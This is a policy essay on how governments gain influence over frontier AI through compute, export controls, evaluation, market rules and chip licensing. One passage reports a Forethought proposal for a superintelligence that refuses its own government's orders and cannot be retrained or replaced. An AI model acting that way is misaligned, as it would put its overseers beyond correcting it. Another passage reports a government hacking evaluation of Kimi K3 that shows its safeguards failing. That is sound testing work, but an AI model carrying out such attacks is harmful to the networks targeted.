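# Sources of political influence over AI development: technical capacity, regulatory power and strategic will

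## What it means for a government to influence AI development

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build them. Governments want these systems for their armies and economies, but fear what hackers might do with them, and some want to examine them before their public release. Companies make most of the decisions, so a government that wants something different has to get a company, or another government, to act differently.

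People disagree about what enables a government to influence AI development. Some point to technical capacity, meaning a country's chips, data centres, models and expert staff. Others think legal authority matters most, or a government's willingness to make sacrifices. Comparing these answers requires knowing at which stages of a model's development a government can act, and what would count as an effect.

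### From chip to user

Developers build AI models using AI chips, specialised processors that handle the enormous number of calculations involved. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and people in the field call the chips and data centres together "compute". In training, the developer runs a vast body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well. The developer then tests what the model can do and how it might cause harm. The developer may release the model as an online service, running on machines it controls, or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The choice matters to governments because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a developer can switch off an online service. Once the model is released, businesses, public bodies and individuals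 use it.

In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues reviewed ten instruments that US law already gave the federal government, and judged how likely the government was to use each on AI for national security reasons. They did not sort the instruments by stage, but most fit one stage well enough.

| Stage | Lever | How it works | Likelihood of use, as Fischer and colleagues saw it in 2021 |
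|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls | Sellers need a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad | Already in use, more to come |
| Data centre | Foreign investment restrictions | A committee of federal agencies reviews foreign stakes in US firms, including owners of critical infrastructure; the president can block a deal | Already in use, more to come |
| Training | Federal research funding | Agencies pay for research and sometimes steer it | Already in use, more to come |
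| Testing | Prepublication screening | Researchers voluntarily send draft papers to a government body, which may advise against publishing parts of them | Unlikely without much greater security concern |
| Release | Secrecy orders | The patent office forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application | Extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| Use | Defense Production Act | The president can require companies to supply products and services for national defence | Unlikely without much greater security concern |

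The testing row is a poor fit. Screening applies to research papers, and none of the ten levers would let officials examine a model before its release, which governments now often ask to do. Secrecy orders are also a weak tool, because they cover only patent applications and AI researchers tend to publish at once. When the US government wanted to restrict a release in June 2026, it used an export control, a lever from another stage. The Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

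Fischer and colleagues also left out diplomacy, informal pressure and any new law. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew up a broader list of 15 levers and related them to three goals: faster innovation at home, slower progress by adversaries, and safe deployment. These goals can conflict. Screening Chinese investors, for example, may keep chip technology out of China, but it also deprives American start-ups of capital. One agency may fund open research while another restricts it, so it is risky to assume that "the government" has a single aim.

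A government can also overlook places where it could act. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, break the production of AI into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and compare them with 117 policy documents from around the world. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents. Liu and Turobov also sort what policies do into six modes: fund, restrict, monitor, require, facilitate and aspire. The last covers goals with no instrument for reaching them, a useful category for reading national AI strategies.

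### When a lever counts as influence

A government has political influence over AI if its actions lead developers or other governments to build, test, release or restrict AI differently than they otherwise would have.

Under this test, a government can get full compliance without having any influence. If a ministry orders every developer to publish a safety policy and every developer already has one, the order changes nothing. Fischer and colleagues note that a government can also use antitrust law just by threatening a lawsuit or holding back from one. If a company behaves differently because it fears a case that never comes, the government has influenced it, though that influence would be hard to document.

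If Britain and the United States both ask a company for the same test, and either request would have been enough, then neither country made a difference individually, so it makes sense to assess the two requests together. A policy can also have influence that its makers did not want, as when a ban on chip sales drives the target country to build up a chip industry.

Owning a resource, using it and changing an outcome are therefore separate things. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI and national sovereignty, Tran (2026) similarly separates resources and formal arrangements from documented operation and from traced outcomes. Tran asks a narrower question, whether public institutions can correct or abandon AI systems they have adopted, but the distinction applies here too because each level requires its own kind of evidence. A statute is enough to establish that an office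 has a mandate, but only its records show whether it does anything. Showing whether its work mattered requires tracing a particular decision to somebody's conduct, and even then the conduct may have another cause, such as a price shock, a budget cut or an unrelated commercial decision.

Tran compared the United States, China and France on this basis and found plenty of material on resources and formal coordination, but much less that followed a complaint through to a correction. Tran leaves the question open where such records are missing, which seems right because their absence does not prove that a government was powerless.

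A government can fund research without using the money to direct it, as a comparison of two American agencies shows. In 2019 the National Science Foundation had a budget of about $8.1 billion, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had $3.4 billion. The foundation funds what expert reviewers recommend and then leaves the researchers in charge. DARPA's managers set milestones, keep in regular contact and influence the technical direction of each project. DARPA therefore has more influence over what its grantees build, with less than half the budget. A government can also lose the influence it has as a buyer. The Defense Department was a key customer of the early semiconductor industry, but according to Fischer and colleagues, its share of chip purchases had fallen below 1% and it had lost most of its influence over the industry's priorities.

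Chip export controls show the other gap, between use and outcome. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Even with this much smuggling, the controls had some influence, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought a good deal more chips openly without them.

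### Three resources, and where they blur

Technical capacity is what an actor can build, run, supply or examine. A country with no frontier developer can still have technical capacity if it employs people who can test frontier models competently. Regulatory power is the legal authority to set conditions on AI and the means to enforce them. It includes market rules, licences and export controls. Strategic will is a government's recognition that AI matters and its readiness to make sacrifices and face retaliation to shape it.

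These categories overlap in practice. Enforcement requires experts, and Tran observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. If such a regulator hires twenty engineers, it gains both technical capacity and regulatory power. Export controls depend on capacity even more directly. Dutch licensing decisions matter abroad because chipmakers want machines made by the Dutch company ASML. A licence requirement would be legally valid but ineffective if buyers could easily get the same product from another country.

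The technical capacity in a country need not belong to its government. Liu and Turobov find that companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, while only one is produced or operated on Swiss soil. Vietnam is the reverse, with one element linked to its own firms and four located on its territory. They stress that neither kind of link establishes government control. The Swiss government would need a law, or at least the companies' cooperation, to make use of those nine positions.

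Strategic will changes technical capacity and regulatory power over time. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, studied the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and argues that the more sharply leaders perceive foreign rivalry in AI, the more they invest in the state's capacities. These include raising money and data, compelling industry, coordinating public goods and gathering information. If so, some of a government's current capacity is the result of its past will. The argument is plausible, but the study only weakly supports it as a general law because Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacities. This excluded any country whose leaders perceived strong rivalry but built no capacity in response.

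A government's practical power under the same statute also depends heavily on its strategic will. Fischer and colleagues point out that many of their ten levers are politically very hard to use in ordinary times but become much easier to use when leaders perceive a national security crisis.

Strategic will is also the easiest of the three to misuse as an explanation. If the only evidence that a government had the will to act is that it acted, then "will explains action" is true by definition and explains nothing. Evidence of will has to be independent of the result, such as money committed, trade given up, or a quarrel with an ally that the government foresaw and accepted. Governments that clearly wanted to act but failed are just as informative.

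### Structural power and who has it

So far influence has meant one actor moving another on a particular matter. The political economist Susan Strange argued that this misses a deeper kind, which she called structural power, the power to set the framework within which others must act. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies the idea to AI and locates structural power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and regulation. Those who control these shape the terms on which everyone else gets access.

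Tran gives the example of a state that keeps full legal jurisdiction over a public service but has no practical way to leave its cloud provider, because leaving would mean rewriting software, moving huge datasets and retraining staff. Ministers then stop considering certain options, even if the provider never threatens anyone.

The counterfactual test applies to structural power in principle but is hard to use in practice. With an order or a lawsuit, one can compare conduct before and after. Structural power has no such date, so one has to imagine the whole industry arranged differently. Herrera acknowledges that Herrera's framework is conceptual and that nobody has yet validated it empirically. Claims of structural power therefore deserve some suspicion when they come without an example of a choice that somebody would otherwise have made.

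Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI systems, and they call all other countries "dependent states", to varying degrees. The two countries' share of training compute is even higher. Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's database of notable models in August 2026, found that they account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

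The United States has far more AI computing power than China, however. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and some 18% in the rest of the world. The American share was higher in the most recent period, at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share would be about 18% if measured by the number of chips, because Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips.

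The distribution of AI compute looks different by owner than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Most of America's compute therefore belongs to these five companies, and the US government has to act through them or influence them. Compute is also not the same as frontier development, since most of it probably does not go to frontier developers.

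These shares can change quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country that bought no new chips would lose more than two thirds of its share within a year. Chips are also scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new data centres and argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage, because it matters more who gets each chip.

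"Everyone else" is a varied group, though. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres. A place with a small share of the world's compute can therefore control something that the owners of the rest depend on, but its government can't necessarily turn that into influence.

### Four questions for any case

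To find out whether a government influenced AI development, and by what means, one can ask of each case:

1. What did the actor want?
2. Which resources did it hold?
3. What changed?
4. What would probably have happened otherwise?

Fischer and colleagues describe an early case in which a government's aim, the resource it used and the result can be distinguished. In December 2016, President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of American shares in Aixtron, a German maker of equipment for producing semiconductors, to protect national security. He used regulatory power, in the form of the president's authority over foreign investment, and the buyer did not get the shares.

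The fourth answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Without the order, the purchase would have faced one fewer obstacle and might well have gone through. It is much harder to say whether Chinese chipmaking would be stronger today, because blocking a purchase closes only one route to the technology, and a determined buyer can try others. Evidence on such questions is usually indirect: what a company had announced before the government intervened, what it did in countries whose governments did nothing, how soon its conduct changed, and whether it changed back after the pressure ended.

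## The argument that technical capacity decides

AI companies have good reason to listen to a government that hosts their data centres, controls a part they can't get elsewhere, or employs people who can find faults in their models. They have much less reason to listen to anyone else. Many policy analysts therefore think that technical capacity decides who has influence, and that countries without it must take whatever the leaders offer.

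The events of June 2026 gave proponents of this argument strong evidence. After the Commerce Department issued an order on Anthropic's two most advanced models, the company switched them off for everybody because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that US officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and never seriously considered the effect on allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president complained publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. But France had no comparable model to use instead.

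On this view, even legal power depends on capacity. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a country that hosts no frontier developer cannot regulate models at the point of creation, so it has to regulate how companies deploy them and what those companies must demonstrate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) grants that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American companies, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

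A government can use technical capacity by building AI at home, supplying something the leading developers need, or employing people who can examine models.

### Building AI at home

Governments that build at home usually call the result sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can develop or deploy on its own terms, with less dependence on foreign suppliers. The government obtains chips, electricity and staff, or pays a domestic company to do so, then trains a model or adapts one released by someone else. Because the operator is subject to its laws, the government can decide how the model works and who uses it without persuading a foreign company. The country can also manage without foreign models, so it can reject a foreign supplier's terms or hold out for better ones.

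Only that last step gives the government influence over anyone abroad. The earlier steps give it valuable independence, but OpenAI has no reason to train its next model differently just because Switzerland has a model of its own.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. South Korea has gone further than most. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about 73 days, on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. But Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 chips, about 65 times as many, as the basic unit at the frontier in 2026.

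Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish running models from training them. The computing infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for a state's government and critical services costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions. They think most states can do both, but that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models independently.

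### What keeping pace would cost

The main obstacle is the rising cost of training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the higher rate in November 2026. These figures cover energy and the chips' depreciation during the run. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a large run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

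Suppose a mid-sized state decides to train one frontier model a year for three years, starting with a $1 billion run in 2027.

| Year | If costs grow 2.4-fold a year | If costs grow 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2028 | $2.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2029 | $5.8 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Total | $9.2 billion | $16.8 billion |

For comparison, Britain has committed £2 billion, or about $2.7 billion, to expanding its public compute by 2030. At the faster rate, nearly three quarters of the total cost falls in the third year, so a government's ability to afford the first two years is little evidence that it could afford to continue.

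These totals are also much too low. They start from $1 billion, the bottom of the range that Woodward and Rogoyski give for models of late 2027. Starting from the top, $3 billion, would bring the three-year total to between $27 billion and $50 billion. The totals also leave out the many experiments and failed attempts that come before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on all compute, including serving customers, was running at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A state project with few customers could avoid much of the spending on serving them, but it would still have to pay for the research.

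Following the frontier a year or two behind is far cheaper than leading it. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which makes three halvings in two years. A model that costs $1 billion to train in 2027 should therefore cost roughly $125 million to reproduce in 2029, even if chips do not improve. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that a determined state can always build last year's model.

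Leicht, who is sceptical of such projects, estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. This includes $275–300 billion for some 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres, and $25 billion to buy out roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries. No single country could pay for it, and he thinks the most likely participants are the EU, Canada and Australia, since Britain, Japan and South Korea rely heavily on American security guarantees. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, Leicht said that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, and that probably no treasury in the world would currently be happy to pay its share.

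Others are more hopeful. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could feasibly build competitive frontier models by pooling their compute, talent and data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presenting the same plan, adds that members would gain more weight in global AI governance. These countries do have the people: between them they have most of the world's top researchers, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*

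Governments trying to catch up with the leading AI companies would find it harder to raise money than those companies do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic building programme, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent the money because Anthropic had promised years of lease payments, and because Google and Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. A new state laboratory would have neither the revenue nor such backers, so taxpayers would carry most of the risk. The EU's tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories" (large public-private data centres) offers up to €10 billion of public money, less than a quarter of the debt behind Anthropic's programme.

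### What a home-built model is worth

Even a state that finds the money will probably have to buy foreign chips. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the sovereign infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. CNAS concludes that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies only shift their dependence to another layer of American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Leicht points out that a frontier project would also need American coding agents, at least at first. US officials who had just judged Anthropic's model too dangerous for the open market would be very unlikely to approve chips for a European equivalent that they couldn't control.

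The United Arab Emirates is an example of this dependence. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its spending on AI thus helped the United States influence Emirati policy. The UAE also had some influence, because it used its capital and energy to bargain for access to advanced models, but it hardly gained technological independence.

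Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, that companies now selling "sovereign" clouds and models to governments get to decide what sovereignty means. They compare this to the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil was already in the ground while AI companies bring the resource with them. If anything, this makes the AI buyer's position weaker, because a state that seized a data centre would soon need new chips from the same suppliers, whereas a state that nationalised its oilfields still had the oil.

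The other main objection is that a government gains little influence over the leading AI developers from a model that lags behind theirs. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Any government with enough chips can use an open-weight model for free, so training its own improves its bargaining position only if its model is better than the free ones, or if those might become unavailable. CNAS finds that all the sovereign models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

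The free alternative might disappear. China could stop its companies from releasing future models openly, and according to reports in July 2026, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. But a government can avoid much of this risk by keeping its own copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which a mid-sized state can easily afford.

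A model that lags behind the frontier can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. It does this better than one of Meta's open-weight models. That is a good reason to build such a model, but it has little to do with influencing frontier developers.

### Four strategies for middle powers

If they cannot train frontier models, middle powers (countries that have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI) have to choose which kind of dependence to accept. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers them four strategies.

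| Strategy | What the state does | Chatham House's examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes very hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, Taiwan | Nobody knows which parts will matter in the 2030s |
| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access | The UAE | The superpower's priorities may change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining with other states | The EU | Members must trust each other and keep to common decisions |
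| Hedge | Mixes suppliers from several countries and builds its own systems where independence is essential | Japan, Singapore | Integration takes money and expertise, and every supplier's government may become suspicious |

Chatham House says that none of the strategies guarantees full sovereignty, but that middle powers can use them to secure "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI". This seems to overstate the influence gained by hedging, which lets a government change suppliers but gives the suppliers little reason to behave differently. An aligned state can bargain hard when it signs up, as the UAE did, but has much less to offer afterwards. Specialising leads most directly to influence, because it gives the leaders something to lose.

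Sharing would increase the influence of any group that managed it, but the United States may object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a bloc of American allies. Reuters reported on the draft in August 2026 but could not establish whether the department would send it.

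### Supplying what the leaders need

A supplier country gains influence when a company there makes something that AI developers or their chip suppliers need and cannot quickly replace. The government must also be able to control what the company sells and credibly threaten to stop sales or attach conditions to them. The buyers, or their government, then give something up to keep the supply.

Several American allies meet the first two conditions. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. This memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI. Control is a bigger problem because American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so a supplier's own government may share control with Washington.

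Analysts disagree about whether to use these positions as threats. Brookings says Europe, Japan and South Korea should not, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes mutual dependence alone will encourage restraint. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends nearly the opposite.

Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), leaving other countries far behind. But the United States might lose the race to China, and it needs its allies' chips and support to win. Forethought therefore advises the allies to help the United States and to insist on access to frontier AI in return. They would get the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. To strengthen their position, it also advises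 them to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy stakes in AI companies and use the technology so widely that cutting them off would be expensive.

The allies should also be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses, which ultimately means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought suggests that they could later demand the means to disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

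If access is not enough to keep the allies strong, the second stage of the plan is to have superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States crush them. Forethought acknowledges that such a promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing over military and political power to an AI.

The first stage is more plausible, and Forethought sensibly advises the allies against building frontier models themselves. The weak point is the threat to turn to China. As Leicht told Reed, the United States could respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence and military support, and losing that support would be especially painful for Europe because of Ukraine. If Washington does not expect a government to accept such losses, that government has little leverage, however good its machines are. The allies would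 also have to act together, since one that broke ranks could collect the rewards.

Brookings looks for strength instead in AI for factories, robots and infrastructure. American companies are less dominant there than in chatbots and cloud services, while Japan, South Korea and Europe have experienced manufacturers and valuable data from their machines. China is a formidable competitor and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price and recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other settings where buyers care which country's law applies to the operator.

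Governments would create a market by committing part of their purchasing to these systems and opening their tenders to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so even a small share would far exceed the gigafactory subsidies. Brookings contrasts Airbus, whose customers placed binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

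The plan could well give middle powers a say over AI in hospitals and ports. It would affect frontier developers less directly. They would have to meet buyers' conditions to sell in those sectors, but that influence would come from purchasing power as much as from technical capacity. The plan would also be slow and expensive. Noetra aims to have its robotics model around fiscal 2030, and Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions.

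### Employing people who can examine models

Testing is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, together with teaching people to operate and adapt AI systems, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A state could fund this work for at least a decade with the $1 billion needed for the hypothetical training run.

The government hires specialists to measure what a model can do, for example by having it attack a simulated company network. A developer gives them access because it wants to know about dangerous flaws, or to tell customers and politicians that outsiders have checked its model. If the testers find something serious, the developer may fix it or delay the release. The government also learns enough to negotiate or legislate without relying on the developer's own account.

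In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They had it attack a simulated corporate network, which took 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot normally do, so the developers had presumably cooperated.

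Such results are very useful to a government deciding whether to allow Kimi K3 in its own networks, but they gave neither institute any power over Moonshot, which had already scheduled the release of the weights for a few days later. Expertise gives a government influence over a developer only if the developer cares about the government's findings and would not have made the same changes after its own tests. The developer can also withdraw any access it gives voluntarily.

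## The argument that regulatory power decides

A law can give a developer a reason to admit government testers, even when it would rather not, by making their access a condition of selling its model, building a data centre or buying more chips. The government does not need a frontier model of its own to set such conditions, just as a food safety agency can regulate food without producing it.

On this view, a government's influence depends on whether developers need its market, its territory or its permission. Trying to catch up with the leading developers is an expensive and unnecessary way to gain influence, whereas rules cost the EU very little, because companies pay to comply and national governments pay for most of the enforcement.

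### The Brussels Effect

The best-known theory of how a market becomes a source of power is the Brussels Effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) describes in *Exporting Standards*. Bradford argues that EU rules often become global rules without a treaty or a threat of sanctions. In the de facto form of the effect, companies that have to follow an EU rule in Europe choose to follow it everywhere. When the EU tightened its chemicals regulation, for example, Dow Chemical made its entire output comply. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rule into their own law.

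Bradford expects companies' compliance with EU rules to lead other governments to adopt similar rules, because companies that have paid to comply will lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on local competitors. The evidence for this is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, could find only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management, that had demonstrably spread this way. They write that governments may also imitate an EU law they admire, accept it in international negotiations, or adopt it to satisfy EU trade conditions.

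The de facto form matters more for frontier AI. Nearly all the developers are in the United States and China, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU. They thought China was more likely to, but not in ways that would restrict its own use of AI. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators. One was Peru, whose similar law adds little to the pressure on OpenAI.

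### Bradford's five conditions and frontier models

Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, regulatory capacity, strict standards, targets that cannot move away, and products that companies cannot easily split by market. Siegmann and Anderljung were the first to apply them fully to AI. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, they examined a draft of the EU's AI Act and tentatively concluded that parts of it would have both kinds of effect.

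**Market size.** Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% based on its share of world GDP, about 20% based on AI spending, and 22% based on its share of the software market. Few companies would give up that much revenue lightly, but the EU's influence over a particular company depends on how much that company earns there. Bradford's example is an EU directive on scrapped cars, which influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but had almost no effect on American ones, because they sold hardly any cars in Europe. The EU has similarly little leverage over a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe.

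A regulator needs people who can write workable rules and detect violations, as well as the authority to punish them. The draft AI Act allowed heavy fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but detection looked weaker. The European Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 extra staff. Enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was not encouraging either. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that found 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Frontier models probably make detection even harder, because a regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of it.

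**Strict standards.** A company that sells one product everywhere has to satisfy its most demanding regulator, so governments with looser rules cannot undercut a strict one. A government that dislikes the EU's rule also gains nothing by passing a stricter one. But a strict rule changes little unless it demands something that developers don't already do. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that some widely available general models already met many of the draft's requirements for high-risk uses.

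A rule on selling AI in Europe is hard to escape because consumers are unlikely to move abroad for a better chatbot. A tax on investors or a rule on training AI in Europe is easier to escape, since the money or the training may move elsewhere. Business customers are more mobile than consumers because a bank, for example, could run its AI system from an office abroad. The draft Act partly closed this gap by also covering systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it.

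*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) treats the condition that products be hard to split between markets as the most important to its analysis. Sometimes the law makes splitting impossible. After the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the two American companies could not merge in the United States alone. In other cases the obstacle is technical, or two production lines cost too much. DVDs, by contrast, are easy to split because distributors give discs different region codes.

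Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in development the compliant version has to diverge from the other one, a split they call forking. Adding a label that tells users they are talking to a machine is a late fork and costs almost nothing. Tesla also made a late fork when it used an update to restrict its Autopilot driving software in Europe but not elsewhere. An early fork, such as using different training data, may require training a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung leave open how often developers could avoid this by filtering a model's answers or giving it a short extra round of training.

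Developers cannot carry out some duties for one market alone. If a developer has to assess risks before training a model, or protect the finished model from theft, that work benefits every country where the model is later sold. A ban on certain answers is much easier to limit to European users. A regulator that wants influence abroad should therefore concentrate on what developers do before and during training.

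### What a developer would choose

When the EU passes a strict rule, a developer can leave the European market, make a separate version for Europe, or apply the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits from each choice. The cost of becoming compliant in the first place matters for the decision to stay. Once the company has decided to stay, it has to pay that cost anyway, so it drops out of the choice between one version and two. If other countries have no conflicting rules, the company will apply the rule everywhere when

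*cost of extending the rule to the rest of the world < cost of keeping two versions.*

The cost of applying European rules worldwide includes extra staff and any sales lost because customers outside Europe prefer the unrestricted model. The cost of keeping a separate version for Europe includes separate development, separate paperwork and working out which users are in Europe.

In a hypothetical example, a company earns a yearly profit of $2 billion in the EU and $8 billion elsewhere, before the costs of the new rule. Complying in the EU costs it $350 million a year, and extending the rule to everyone else costs another $200 million. Keeping two versions costs $50 million if a filter is enough, but $600 million if the company has to train a second model.

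| Yearly profit in each case | Leave the EU | Separate EU version | Apply the rule everywhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter is enough | $8.00 billion | $9.60 billion | $9.45 billion | Separate version |
| The EU version needs its own training | $8.00 billion | $9.05 billion | $9.45 billion | Everywhere |
| Same, but complying in Europe costs $2 billion | $8.00 billion | $7.40 billion | $7.80 billion | Leave |
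| Own training at the original compliance cost, but business outside the EU is four times as large | $32.00 billion | $33.05 billion | $32.85 billion | Separate version |

The company switches from two versions to one when keeping two costs more than $200 million. With separate training, it leaves Europe only if complying there costs more than $1.8 billion, over five times the original figure. A wide range of rules would therefore be costly to the company without driving it out.

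The last row shows the case where the cost of extending the rule grows with the business outside Europe, to $800 million. A second training run is then cheaper. In this example, the size of the European market determines whether the company stays, but not whether it makes one version or two. If AI companies grow much faster outside Europe, they will have more reason to make a separate European version. Rising training costs give them less reason to do so, since they make a second model more expensive.

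### Permission to buy chips

A rule on what can be sold in a market leaves a developer free to train any model and sell it elsewhere. A government can act before a model reaches the market if the developer operates on its territory or needs its permission to obtain an essential input. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to advanced chips in this way.

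Under Belfield's plan, special rules would apply to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations, initially 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer would notify its government before starting. Over time, the government could also demand a risk assessment, strong security and independent tests, and eventually require approval for training and release. Operators of large data centres would report how their customers use the chips, so nobody could train a frontier model in secret. Only developers that complied would be allowed to accumulate enough chips for frontier training.

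Belfield would then extend the system abroad. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. To enforce this, officials would give every such chip an identity number, record each change of owner and carry out random audits. Belfield borrows the idea from the control of nuclear materials and argues that chips are easier to control in one way. Each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3.

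A developer can't avoid this rule by making a separate version, as it could with a market rule, because without permission it can't build the model at all. The threat of losing access to new chips is also serious, because a developer without them would soon fall behind, even if it kept its old ones.

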